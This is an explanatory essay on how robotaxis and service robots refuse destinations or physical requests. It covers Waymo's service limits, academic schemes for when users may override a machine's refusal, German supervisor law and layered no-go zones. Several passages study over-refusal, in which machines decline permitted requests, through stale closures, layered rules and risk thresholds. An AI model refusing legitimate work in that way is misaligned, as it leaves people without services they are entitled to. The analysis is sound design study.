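# How robotaxis and service robots should decline a destination or a physical request

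## Who asks, who sets the limits, and what counts as a refusal

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Delivery robots bring meals and parcels along the pavement, and household robots fetch, lift and clean. All of them take instructions from the public, including some they should refuse, such as driving to an address behind a police cordon, stopping in a bus lane, or carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler. A human driver or helper would refuse on the spot, but a machine can refuse only if its makers have given it a way to do so. A company, usually overseen by a regulator, has therefore decided many of the answers before anyone makes a request.

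Robotaxis provide much of the evidence on how this works because they already run at scale. The largest American service is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to a company figure reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The fleet numbered about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the company's target as 20,000 by the end of 2027.

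*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, based on quarterly data from the California Public Utilities Commission. At that volume, a refusal that affects one ride in a hundred would happen about 500 times a day in the state.

### One request and the people behind it

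Suppose a rider enters a restaurant's address. The app accepts the request and sends a car, but it sets the drop-off point around the corner and tells the rider to expect a four-minute walk. Waymo lists the usual reasons in its help pages: closed roads, traffic, construction, pedestrians and cyclists, parked cars, and kerbs where stopping is illegal.

Riders have a fair amount of say over where the car goes and stops, but only through requests. They can pick another suggested spot, move the pin on the map, change the destination during the ride, end the trip early with a pull-over button, or, on arrival, ask the car to pull ahead to the next eligible stopping place. Even if they place the pin by hand, they may still have to walk. They cannot drive the car themselves, and Waymo's rider rules put the driver's seat, steering wheel, pedals and gear shifter off limits.

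The vehicle's software picks the actual spot. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the Commission that contains the company's passenger safety plan, says the software gives safety priority but also weighs stopping and parking laws, ride quality and effects on the neighbourhood, such as congestion. It uses live kerb conditions and detailed maps.

The operator is the company that runs the fleet and answers for it to regulators. It decides where and when the cars run and writes the rules for riders. Waymo keeps the right to change its operating limits, including geographic areas, for some or all of its cars at various times. It can also suspend a rider's account without notice and at its sole discretion.

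Two groups of staff can affect a trip in progress, but a rider who wants to argue about the walk will reach only rider support. Rider support staff typically answer a call or chat within 60 seconds. They can hold a car at the pickup point for someone who is struggling to reach it, arrange a replacement ride after an interruption, or end a trip if they learn of apparently criminal behaviour. The other group, remote assistance staff, answers queries from the car's software when it needs help with a scene. They return information or a suggestion, usually within seconds, while the software continues to drive. Waymo describes one narrow exception, in which a separate event response team can move a car remotely, at very low speed and over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

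California splits the regulation of robotaxis between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission sets the terms on which they may carry passengers. Police officers can drive a Waymo car away once the event response team authorises a switch to manual mode. Some public safety agencies also send the company rapid notice of avoidance areas, which emergency officials order automated vehicles to leave and stay out of.

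Bystanders have no way to give a car instructions, but they can easily stop one by crowding the road or by tampering with its external sensors, which triggers a safe stop. In the restaurant case, one badly parked van may be the only reason for the walk.

### The limits and their names

The widest limit is the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its makers designed the vehicle to handle. The domain Waymo set out in January 2026 covered large parts of northern and southern California. It included all types of road, all speed limits, every hour of the day and nearly all weather, except widespread snow or ice on the roadway.

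The service area is the part of the approved territory where the operator currently offers rides, and its expansion can lag well behind approval. The DMV approved a territory that included San Diego and Sacramento in November 2025, but the Commission didn't approve the expansion until mid-August 2026, as Hubbard notes, and Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually. In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Someone who lived just outside the old boundary could be refused a ride and then offered one a few days later, without learning from either answer whether the obstacle had been the car, the permit or the company's launch schedule.

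A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a machine may not cross, or inside which it must behave differently. Operators use geofences, often in several layers, to turn decisions about territory into rules that software can apply.

The minimal risk condition is the low-risk state, usually a safe stop, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue. California's regulations use the term for cases where the driving system fails or a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. Waymo uses it more broadly. Its cars are supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever they encounter a situation outside their operating limits, even if every component is working.

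### Four forms of refusal

It is more useful to define a refusal as any case where the service, because of some limit, does not do what the rider asked. Counting only a flat "no" would leave out most of what riders encounter, including the corner drop-off and several very different cases.

The simplest form of refusal is rejection, where the rider makes a request and the service turns it down. Under its rules, Waymo can reject a ride if, for example, there is a fifth passenger, the car was ordered for somebody else, or a 16-year-old is travelling alone outside the Phoenix area (in Phoenix, teenagers can hold accounts linked to a parent's). Rejection is annoying, but the rider at least knows it has happened and can dispute it.

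In the restaurant case, the robotaxi partly fulfils the request by stopping a walk away from the destination. The app shows the walking time before the rider commits. How much this counts as a refusal depends on the rider. A four-minute walk is easy for most people, but for someone who cannot walk that far, the service has in effect declined the trip. Waymo offers a setting that minimises walking but makes the ride longer, and in some areas riders can use the app to book a wheelchair-accessible van with a human driver.

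A robotaxi can also refuse by ending a trip early. It accepts the destination and sets off, but stops somewhere else, for example because of ice or because rider support has seen what looks like a crime. This form of refusal can leave the passenger worse off than any other, since it may drop them off in a place they did not choose. It is also hard for the operator to overlook, because the onboard software immediately alerts the company's operational teams when it detects an interruption.

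A service can also refuse a destination by never offering it in the app. Before the Commission's approval in August 2026, a resident of Sacramento could not take a paid Waymo ride across town, and no one told them so. This form of refusal is the hardest to see because it happens before anyone makes a request, so there is no refusal to log, and the person affected may never open the app. Some people do write in, and rider support has a case category called "request for Waymo service area expansion". But the number who write in is a poor measure of how many went without a ride.

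Public data do not fill the gap. Hubbard found that the area in Waymo's quarterly report had grown from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18. But the public version leaves out the number of trips in each tract, so an outsider cannot tell a tract with thousands of rides from a tract with none. Changes in total ridership sometimes give a hint. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and brought them back gradually from the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week over July and August, then rose sharply to about 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the dip fits the freeway pause. Many riders may have seen a slower route and quietly made other plans, but weak summer demand would produce much the same numbers.

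### Refusal or malfunction

To a passenger, a car that stops because it has reached a limit looks much like one that has broken down. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions riders experiencing sudden stops and wrong turns. Any of these could be a fault, but a "wrong" turn could equally be a detour around a closure that another car in the fleet recently found. The broad use of the minimal risk condition adds to the confusion, because a failed sensor and an icy road can both end in the same manoeuvre.

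The operator may not know the cause of a stop at first either. According to Waymo's plan, staff look at camera feeds and other signals after an interruption to work out possible reasons. So a message on the passenger's screen in the first few seconds can be honest about the stop but vague about the reason.

One workable test for telling a deliberate refusal from a malfunction is whether the operator, after seeing the full record, would want the same outcome next time. The operator would want the car to stop again for ice on the road, so that stop is a refusal. A stop because the software mistook a drifting plastic bag for a child would be a malfunction. Some cases fall between the two, such as a car that avoids a street because of a closure that ended an hour ago. The rule was deliberate and sensible, but the information was out of date, so the result was over-refusal, meaning that the service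 refused a request it should have carried out.

The published count of remote assistance stops doesn't measure either. Waymo's cars made 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Hubbard shows that the number of stops tracks miles driven more closely than rides given, and nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard. Many of the stops must therefore have inconvenienced no passenger.

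A malfunction can also cause unsafe compliance, in which a machine carries out a request it should have refused. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's cars entered a stretch of US 101, near Burlingame, that was closed for roadworks. The next day, on Interstate 280, a fourth car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A passenger in such a car may not notice anything wrong until it passes the traffic cones.

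### What a rule decides and what it leaves open

Some refusals follow from fixed rules that can be written in advance, such as the permit boundary, the ban on driverless operation in widespread snow, the minimum age, the limit of four riders, and the ban on stopping at a red kerb. The same facts always lead to the same answer, so a complaint has to be about the rule.

Other decisions depend on software that interprets a scene, such as which stretch of kerb is free, whether the flashing lights ahead mark an emergency, and whether a row of cones closes the lane or only narrows it. This software relies heavily on models trained on examples, and no one can list its answers beforehand. People make a smaller set of decisions. Rider support judges whether behaviour in the car looks criminal, event response decides whether to hand the car to a police officer, and managers choose which neighbourhoods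 to open next.

In practice the categories depend on each other. A firm rule such as "Do not enter an active work zone" works only as well as the car can recognise a work zone and act on it. Popa recounts that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once in 2026 over this problem and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. After the November incidents, the DMV stopped relying on the cars to recognise and avoid work zones, and on 11 November it modified Waymo's deployment permit to bar driverless operation on every freeway in the state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

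The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways instead of relying on them to recognise roadworks. The rule is crude because most of the freeway miles it excludes have no roadworks, but software can apply it using only a map. The ban stays until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

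## Sorting a request: the grounds for refusing and who may lift them

The reason a machine refuses a request, or the ground for the refusal, largely determines who may overrule it. Designers have to tell apart the refusals a passenger can lift and those they can't, and the obvious way is to ask why the machine is refusing. When the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, no passenger could overrule a car's refusal to use one, however good their reason. A passenger who dislikes a drop-off point, however, can pick another in the app.

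### Five tests for a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that a command must meet before a robot accepts it. The two roboticists, then at Tufts University, started from research on human conversation, which treats understanding a request and agreeing to it as separate steps. Their tests are:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do the task?
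2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do the task now, and is it normally able to?
3. **Goal priority and timing.** Can it do the task right now?
4. **Social role and obligation.** Does its role oblige it to do this?
5. **Normative permissibility.** Would the task violate any principle?

A robotaxi with a flat battery can refuse a trip on grounds of capacity, and one that already has a passenger can refuse on grounds of timing. If a stranger on the pavement tells it to drive off, it can refuse on grounds of social role.

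Most earlier robots could decline only because of ignorance or inability. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system to cover every kind of excuse, so they wrote a rule for role and permissibility as well:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts goal φ if it has an obligation to pursue φ and no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can order ordinary tasks, but only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. Permission to leave a task undone comes from a single principle, which counts a task as unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot. Taken literally, this principle would let a robotaxi decline every trip, since any drive could hurt someone. A working system also needs a threshold for acceptable risk.

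The demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the software accepted the goal and switched on the sonar, which detected no surface ahead. The robot declined and gave that reason. The person repeated the command, and this time the software rejected it before trying, because it had stored the information about the edge. Then the person said, "I will catch you." The robot said okay and, at the next command, walked forward.

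The person in this exchange supplies a new fact that makes a fall less harmful, rather than offering to take the blame for one. The rule about edges allows this kind of exception. "I will catch you" is a much better reason to lift a refusal than "I will pay for the damage", at least if it is true. The paper describes no check on whether the person could catch the robot. The work is also a proof of concept, with hand-written code for the explanations and no trial with outside users.

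Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats this procedure as a starting point for the wider question of when a machine should override its human teammates. Briggs and Scheutz returned to it with Williams and another co-author in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, which separates when to reject a harmful command from how to word the rejection. Both problems differ somewhat from deciding who has the final say.

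### Who gets the last word

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that refuses a request must give reasons, and that people must be able to override it in at least some situations because machines are sometimes wrong.

In Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, the machine checks, in order, whether a task is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it is efficient. A request can fail on efficiency because the machine has something more important to do or because another machine is already responsible for the job. Slavkovik and colleagues say they added this last check partly because Briggs and Scheutz did not consider that a robot may have its own schedule. That criticism is a little harsh, since Briggs and Scheutz do include a test for priority and timing.

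The ground then determines whether the user may lift the refusal:

| Ground for refusing | May the user lift it? | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | Nothing would help |
| It endangers the user | Yes | Authority to override, and acceptance of liability |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No | Nothing would help |
| It endangers the machine | Only in an emergency | Authority to override, and acceptance of liability |
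| It is unethical | Yes | A dialogue about the norm, and acceptance of liability |
| It is antisocial | Yes | A dialogue about the norm, and acceptance of liability |
| It is illegal | Yes | A dialogue about the norm, and acceptance of liability |
| It is inefficient | Only in an emergency | Authority to override, and acceptance of liability |

The argument for letting users lift norm-based refusals is that even autonomous machines are tools that extend a person's will. On this view, a person should be able to make the machine break a norm if they understand that they are breaking it and accept liability.

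This is a five-page position paper without a working system, and its authors call it a sketch. It is still useful to test because each row makes a specific claim, and several of those claims fail when applied to real driving.

### Illegal acts that endanger other people

In one of the paper's examples, a passenger orders a taxi to make an illegal U-turn, pointing out that the street is empty and there are no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn is still illegal. Under the table's rules, however, the passenger can get the U-turn by accepting liability, even without the rush to hospital that the paper adds in another version.

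But a U-turn can also endanger oncoming traffic, and the table forbids users to lift a refusal on that ground. Which row applies?

Checking safety before law does not solve the table's problem of letting users lift refusals of illegal acts. Under that order, a visibly dangerous U-turn is refused as unsafe, and the passenger cannot lift the refusal. Users can lift refusals only for illegal acts that have already passed the safety check. But the safety check must then catch every danger that traffic law is meant to prevent. A ban on U-turns is useful partly because drivers and sensors are sometimes wrong about a street being empty.

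Much of traffic law protects people outside the car. Germany's road code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), opens with a general duty not to harm or endanger anyone else, and not to obstruct or annoy them more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. A passenger's promise to accept liability may help pay a cyclist's hospital bill, but it doesn't prevent the crash, and the cyclist never agreed to the risk.

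The passenger also cannot take on the operator's risks. After the work-zone incidents in November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit, and no passenger could have taken that consequence on Waymo's behalf. Approval rules apply to the vehicle, regardless of who is riding in it. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Validating a car's behaviour would make little sense if each rider could then change it.

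A designer can resolve the conflict by sorting laws according to whom they protect. If a law protects anyone outside the car, a refusal based on it belongs in the row for danger to others, and no rider may lift it, even if the software detects no danger at that moment. This leaves few traffic laws for which a rider may lift a refusal.

Someone may still need to lift them. A car behind a broken-down lorry may have to cross a solid line to get past, and stopping there all afternoon would be a silly way to obey the law. German law gives this decision to a trained human outside the car. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, the procedure works like this:

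- If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
- It proposes a manoeuvre to a human, the technical supervisor, and sends data on the situation.
- The supervisor decides whether to release the manoeuvre.
- If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the car checks it, and it must stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or bystanders.

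So a human can lift a refusal based on law alone, but nobody can lift one based on danger to people. The passenger has no part in either decision. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) lists the same safeguard against dangerous instructions from the supervisor in its account of the act, which passed in July 2021. The regime is still in force, and a law of May 2026 amended its detailed rules, which are set out in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022).

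The arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help. If the car fails to recognise a solid line, it will cross the line without requesting approval. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor is not a substitute driver and has no duty to watch the car constantly.

### Danger to the user, and refusals for convenience

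Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about users who put themselves at risk. Early in the paper they discuss a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. They say the human should have no choice when obeying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or someone else. A page later they argue that a user should be able to lift a refusal that protects only that user, and the table uses this later view.

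Both positions have merit. Adults take risks all the time, and a machine that forbids them would be insufferable. But the guide dog's owner isn't choosing to take a risk, because they don't know about the car. The paper's opposing example is a surgeon who wants to use a risky approach that a medical robot has refused. This is an odd example of accepting a risk to oneself, since the patient bears the risk.

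The two examples suggest that a user should be able to lift a refusal if they know what the danger is, the likely harm is minor, and it falls on them alone. A rider who wants to get out beside a large puddle meets all three conditions. The guide dog's owner does not know about the car, and telling them would probably end the argument. Where the likely harm is severe and immediate, the earlier passage in the paper seems right for a commercial service, because the operator cannot tell in a few seconds whether a rider is drunk, confused or under pressure from someone else in the car.

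The efficiency row has a different fault. In the text, a person may most reasonably reject a refusal when a cleaning robot won't mop up a spill because another robot will do that floor later. But the table allows people to reject efficiency refusals only in an emergency, so a homeowner would have to declare one to get the kitchen floor mopped.

Refusals made for efficiency can prevent two sorts of loss. The cleaning robot's refusal protects a timetable, which its owner can change at will. A nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient is having a cardiac arrest is also setting priorities, but overruling it could harm the other patient. The designer should ask who loses if the robot complies. If only the user loses, the user can decide. If the operator loses, the operator can set a price or a waiting time. If another person's safety is at stake, the refusal should be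 classed under danger to others.

That question also deals with the table's row on unethical requests, which looks alarming as it stands. One of the paper's examples of such a request is to write phishing emails and send them to a database of users. The table would let a user force the machine to do this after a dialogue and accepting liability, although the people harmed would be those who receive the emails.

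The order of the checks also matters because a request can fail on several grounds at once. If the machine reports only the first failure, the user may lift that ground and assume the request will now be accepted. Slavkovik and colleagues have the machine deliberate again after an override, which would catch the next failure, but the user might then have to contest several refusals in turn. It seems simpler to run all the checks at the start and apply the strictest answer.

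### Six requests to a robotaxi

The revised scheme gives the following answers to six things that a passenger might plausibly ask.

| Request | Ground | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an address outside the service area | Design limit, permit or launch plan, depending on the boundary | The operator, within its permit | No, but offer the nearest drop-off inside the area |
| Stop in a bus lane | Illegal, and obstructs other people | Lawmakers, with the software applying the rule | No, but stop at the next legal kerb |
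| Go faster | Illegal above the limit, and possibly dangerous below it | Lawmakers above the limit, the driving software below it | No, but offer a quicker route if one exists |
| Drive off-road | Outside the design domain, and may damage the car | The operator | No, but stop at the nearest safe point on the road |
| Carry six people in a five-seat car | Illegal, and dangerous to those on board | The operator | Stay parked, and offer a second car |
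| Enter a closed street | Official closure, and danger to people behind it | The police or road authority | No, but stop outside, and check any report that the street has reopened |

**An address outside the service area** is often off limits only because of the permit or the launch schedule, although it looks like a case of infeasibility, which no user can lift. The system should record which boundary the request hit, because a manager can move a launch boundary, while changing a permit boundary requires the regulator. The rider gets the same answer today in either case, and should get it before the ride starts. Otherwise, the rider may learn about the boundary only when the car stops, since the German bill requires a car that reaches the edge of its approved area to stop in the safest place it can find with its hazard lights on.

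The original table is most clearly wrong about **the bus lane**. Stopping there is usually illegal, and a rider's offer to accept liability for the fine should not lift the refusal, because the stop delays everyone on the bus and forces any passing cyclist to swerve around the car. Where local law lets taxis stop in a bus lane, this ground for refusing does not apply, and the map should reflect that. A breakdown in the lane is different because the car is trying to reach a minimal risk condition and nobody requested the stop.

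**Going faster** can mean exceeding the speed limit or speeding up within it. The car should refuse to exceed the limit because doing so is illegal. Driving at 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone would cut a three-mile trip from six minutes to four and a half, but the braking distance would grow by nearly 80 per cent, because it rises with the square of the speed. People crossing the road would bear much of that risk. Below the limit, the car may be slow because of rain or a parked school bus, and a passenger in the back seat is badly placed to judge. If the software simply drives more slowly than it needs to, the complaint is fair, but the operator should fix it by changing the software for everyone.

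**Driving off-road** is the paper's example of a trip that is safe for the passenger but harmful to the vehicle. The table would allow it in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues then ask who has the right to damage the vehicle. A robotaxi passenger does not, having only hired a ride. The operating limits matter more, though, because Waymo designed its cars for all types of road, which does not include fields. The German code also requires vehicles to use the carriageway, so a short cut over the pavement would be illegal, as well as dangerous to others, even if it did not damage the car.

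**A sixth passenger** could get in under the original table, because users may lift refusals based on danger to themselves and on illegality. This cannot be right when the party includes a child, or a friend who does not like to object. An unbelted passenger can also injure the others in a crash. Section 23 of the German road code, reproduced in Haufe's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung § 23 Sonstige Pflichten von Fahrzeugführenden*, makes the driver responsible for ensuring that the occupants comply with the rules and do not make the vehicle less safe. A robotaxi has no driver. The German bill requires the car's equipment to obey the rules addressed to drivers, and requires the vehicle's keeper to make arrangements for the rest. Either way, the companies behind the car are responsible for counting the passengers. Waymo sets a stricter limit of four riders.

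**The closed street** differs from the others because an officer at the scene may have the authority to lift the refusal and wave the car through. In April 2026 the UK proposed UN guidance on such instructions, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises. Automated vehicles would need strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents, including an instruction to avoid a specific road. The instructions might come by siren, light, loudspeaker or written sign. Manufacturers could meet the requirement with remote intervention or by letting the officer drive.

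A rider cannot lift any of these six refusals by accepting liability. But a rider can sometimes supply a fact that removes the ground for refusing, much as the person who promised to catch the robot did. The street may have reopened an hour ago, or what the system counted as a sixth passenger may be a cello. The system should treat such a statement as a reason to check again. Remote assistance staff could look at the street through the car's cameras instead of taking the rider's word. If the ground no longer applies, the refusal lapses. Otherwise, lifting it requires an override from someone with the authority to grant one, and a record of that override.

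### Fixed rules against case-by-case reasoning

Most of the answers in the table could go into a list of fixed rules, which Slavkovik and colleagues describe as the simplest of three designs. The machine refuses any command on a preset list, which can depend on the task, the setting or the person asking. In the second design, the machine reasons through the four checks when triggered by something such as a low battery or a possible breach of a norm. In the third, it learns from experience which commands to scrutinize.

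The case for fixed rules is strong in a car. The operator can test each rule before the car carries passengers, the regulator can read it, and riders get the same answer every time. The car can also fully explain a refusal in one sentence, such as "this car cannot stop in bus lanes." Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that a list of rules makes decisions easier to justify and override, but find it not very robust.

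A robot that follows a fixed list of grounds for refusal will refuse harmless requests that happen to match an entry, as happens with the freeway ban, and accept dangerous ones that nobody thought to include. For example, a guide dog that always crossed on green would lead its owner into the path of the car, and only a judgement about that particular driver prevents this. Mirsky describes disobedience in assistive machines such as guide robots as a context-sensitive process, and that seems necessary for a robot leading a blind person across a road.

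Reasoning has drawbacks, most obviously delay. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that a machine would be less efficient if it examined every command, which is why they use triggers. Another drawback is that answers change. In one of their examples, a driverless car stops letting people take the wheel at night after too many night-time accidents under human control. That may well be sensible, but someone who was allowed to drive home on Friday night and refused on Saturday would need a good explanation.

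A more serious worry is that some commands don't get full scrutiny while the machine is learning. In the design that Slavkovik and colleagues sketch, the machine begins by fully scrutinizing only commands picked at random and looks for patterns in the results. That risk may be tolerable for a robot that fetches sandwiches, but a robotaxi would have to do this learning in simulation.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) offers some evidence from a simulation in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or suggest something else. In one scenario shown to human raters, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity.

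The study compared several ways of training the robot. One was action masking, which removes forbidden choices, such as complying when the risk is high. It eliminated unsafe compliance. Another method set a limit on violations and penalised the robot for exceeding it on average. This made the robot more cautious but less efficient at its tasks. The mask is in effect a fixed rule inside a learned system, and it did better than training the system to learn restraint. But the commands were simulated and came with a risk score. A real car has to estimate the risk, and a mask will not block an action that the car has wrongly scored as safe.

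In the simulation, a robot that reasons can also ask clarifying questions, which a robot following a bare rule cannot. Each question halves the spread of the error in the robot's risk estimate. Suppose the robot refuses when its estimate is above 0.5, the true risk is 0.4, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2. It will wrongly refuse about 31 per cent of the time. After one question, that falls to about 16 per cent. If the true risk is 0.6, the chance of wrongly complying falls by the same amount. Few safety measures reduce both kinds of error at once, and asking a question takes only a few seconds of the rider's time.

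However, a sliding standard is harder to check than a fixed one. The paper's formula, for example, raises the robot's risk threshold when the person's trust is low or their mood is bad. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that this biases the robot towards refusing, but under their simplest rule the robot refuses when risk exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold would make it refuse less often. A mistake like this could go unnoticed in a deployed system for months, whereas a mistake in a rule about bus lanes would show up on the first day. A sliding standard may also be unfair, since two riders who ask for the same stop on the same street should probably get the same answer, even if one of them is in a bad mood.

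It makes sense for a robotaxi to use both fixed rules and reasoning software. The rules set the limits that protect other people or come from a regulator, and the software works within them. The software may add a refusal when it detects a danger the rules don't cover, but only a human with the right authority may lift one. In the German model, even that human cannot order the car to endanger someone.

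Using several layers increases over-refusal, because each layer can wrongly refuse a request. If the rules wrongly refuse one request in a hundred, and the reasoning software wrongly refuses one in a hundred of the rest, the total is just under 2 per cent. An operator can reduce this by keeping the list of fixed rules short and giving temporary entries a review time. A speed limit can stay on the list for years, but someone needs to review a street closure the same evening.

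## Setting and changing the no-go zone

A robotaxi's software has to apply both permit boundaries that may last for years and street closures that end the same night. Different people set these limits for different reasons, and a destination has to be allowed under all of them.

### One address, four layers

The widest layer is the approved domain, the operational design domain set out in the permit. The service area is smaller and lies within that domain. The operator can impose temporary restrictions, such as stopping rides in a city during a storm. Emergency officials can also order cars out of an avoidance area, which may cover only a few blocks.

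At any time t, the open part of the map is

O(t) = (A(t) ∩ S(t)) \ (R(t) ∪ E(t))

where A is the approved domain, S the service area, R everything under a temporary restriction, and E every avoidance area. So a place must lie inside the approved domain and the service area, and outside all restrictions and avoidance areas. Each layer works as a veto, and none can restore what another has removed. A manager who adds a street to the service area does not reopen it if the fire department has closed it.

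The same test applies to the whole route. A restaurant on an open street is still out of reach if every road to it is closed, or if the car has nowhere legal to stop nearby.

In an invented case, a rider asks at 6 p.m. on a rainy Friday in December 2026 to go to a restaurant in San Francisco. At 7.10, a fire dispatcher learns of a gas leak and orders driverless cars out of the four blocks around the restaurant for two hours. At 7.30, another rider asks to go to the same restaurant.

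| Layer | At 6 p.m. | At 7.30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Approved domain | Open, because it includes city streets in the rain. Freeways have been off limits since November, so the car takes surface streets | Open |
| Service area | Open | Open |
| Temporary restrictions | Open, with a detour around roadworks that another car found | Open, and the roadworks have finished |
| Avoidance area | None | Closed until 9.10, unless an official extends the order |
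| Answer | Accept | Refuse the address, and offer a drop-off outside the zone |

The system refuses the second rider even though three of the four layers still permit the trip. If it records only that the address is unavailable, rider support can't tell them to try again after 9.10. The limits of the approved domain alone could also have made the address unavailable. For example, if snow settled across San Francisco, which is unlikely, the restaurant would be outside the domain until the snow melted.

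### The approved domain and the case for a hard edge

Waymo's approved domain excludes little besides widespread snow and ice. The list of roads in its January 2026 filing includes parking lots and driveways. The cars tend to slow down as rain or fog gets worse.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the approved domain. Waymo counts as a manufacturer because it installs the driving system. A passenger can't persuade a car that meets this standard to drive itself outside the domain, because its software has no option to do so.

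The company must apply for an amended permit to expand the conditions in which its cars may drive, for example by adding territory or a type of road, or by raising their top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For an ordinary passenger car, it must drive at least 25,000 more autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain and update its safety case. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial service, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV may bring in outside experts to help evaluate the safety case, and that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

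This procedure is the best argument for a hard boundary, because the evidence for a car's safety comes from particular roads in particular conditions. The car might drive well elsewhere, but nobody has tested it there, and neither a passenger nor a support agent can do so during a trip. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, but it still validates the technology before starting driverless operation in any new area.

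The 25,000-mile requirement is modest. Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in under nine hours even if each trip were only a mile long, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

A more serious limit is that a hard boundary protects people only from conditions outside it. Waymo's approved domain included every type of road and nearly all weather, but the company's trouble in 2026 came from freeway roadworks and flooded streets. "Freeways" covers both an empty road at dawn and a midnight lane closure with a police car parked across it. Even if a domain this broad is approved and perfectly enforced, the cars can still meet situations they handle badly.

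The edge of a no-go zone can also create a danger, because a car that stops there may block other traffic. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, warned that a car unable to use unmapped roads might block them during an evacuation. On a freeway, a car might be unable to follow a detour if its map leaves out shoulders, exit ramps and nearby access roads.

The DMV requires each manufacturer to describe in its application how the car will react outside its domain. The car might move a safe distance from active lanes, for example, or continue until it reaches a safe place to stop. The rules adopted in April 2026 also widened the definition of minimal risk condition to a stable stop when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The definition now covers a car that has no fault but has reached a boundary, which brings the state's usage closer to Waymo's.

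### When the boundary is a business decision

The safety argument for the approved domain does not automatically apply to the service area. An address may be inside the domain but outside the service area because the company is still validating its cars there, is short of vehicles or staff, or expects too few rides to make the area worthwhile.

Staffing is a plausible reason to delay opening a city because Waymo sizes its rider support team according to service levels and adds capacity as ridership grows. If the company opened a city before hiring enough agents, passengers would wait longer for help. Delaying for this reason is reasonable, but residents can't infer from it whether a robotaxi could drive safely down their street.

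Shrinking a service area is easier than expanding it. An operator is free to give up territory because the DMV does not list that among the changes that need an amended application. Waymo, for example, mentions in its filing restrictions at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather.

An operator needs to be able to shrink its service area when a storm arrives, without waiting for a regulator's approval. But it could use the same control to remove a neighbourhood where rides lose money, and riders would see the same message in both cases. The person who changes the boundary should therefore have to record the reason at the time. Otherwise, the operator could easily label any change "safety" afterwards, and if it uses that label for every boundary, it will find it harder to convince people when the danger is real.

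### The freeway and flood suspensions of May 2026

Waymo used temporary restrictions heavily in the spring of 2026. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) traces the flood restrictions to 20 April, when a driverless Waymo entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. In May, the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because a software flaw could let them enter flooded roads with higher speed limits.

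Waymo had not finished a remedy when it filed the recall, so it sent the cars a temporary update that limited their operation in places and at times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The cars could not yet be relied on to avoid every flooded road, so the company tried to keep them away from roads likely to flood.

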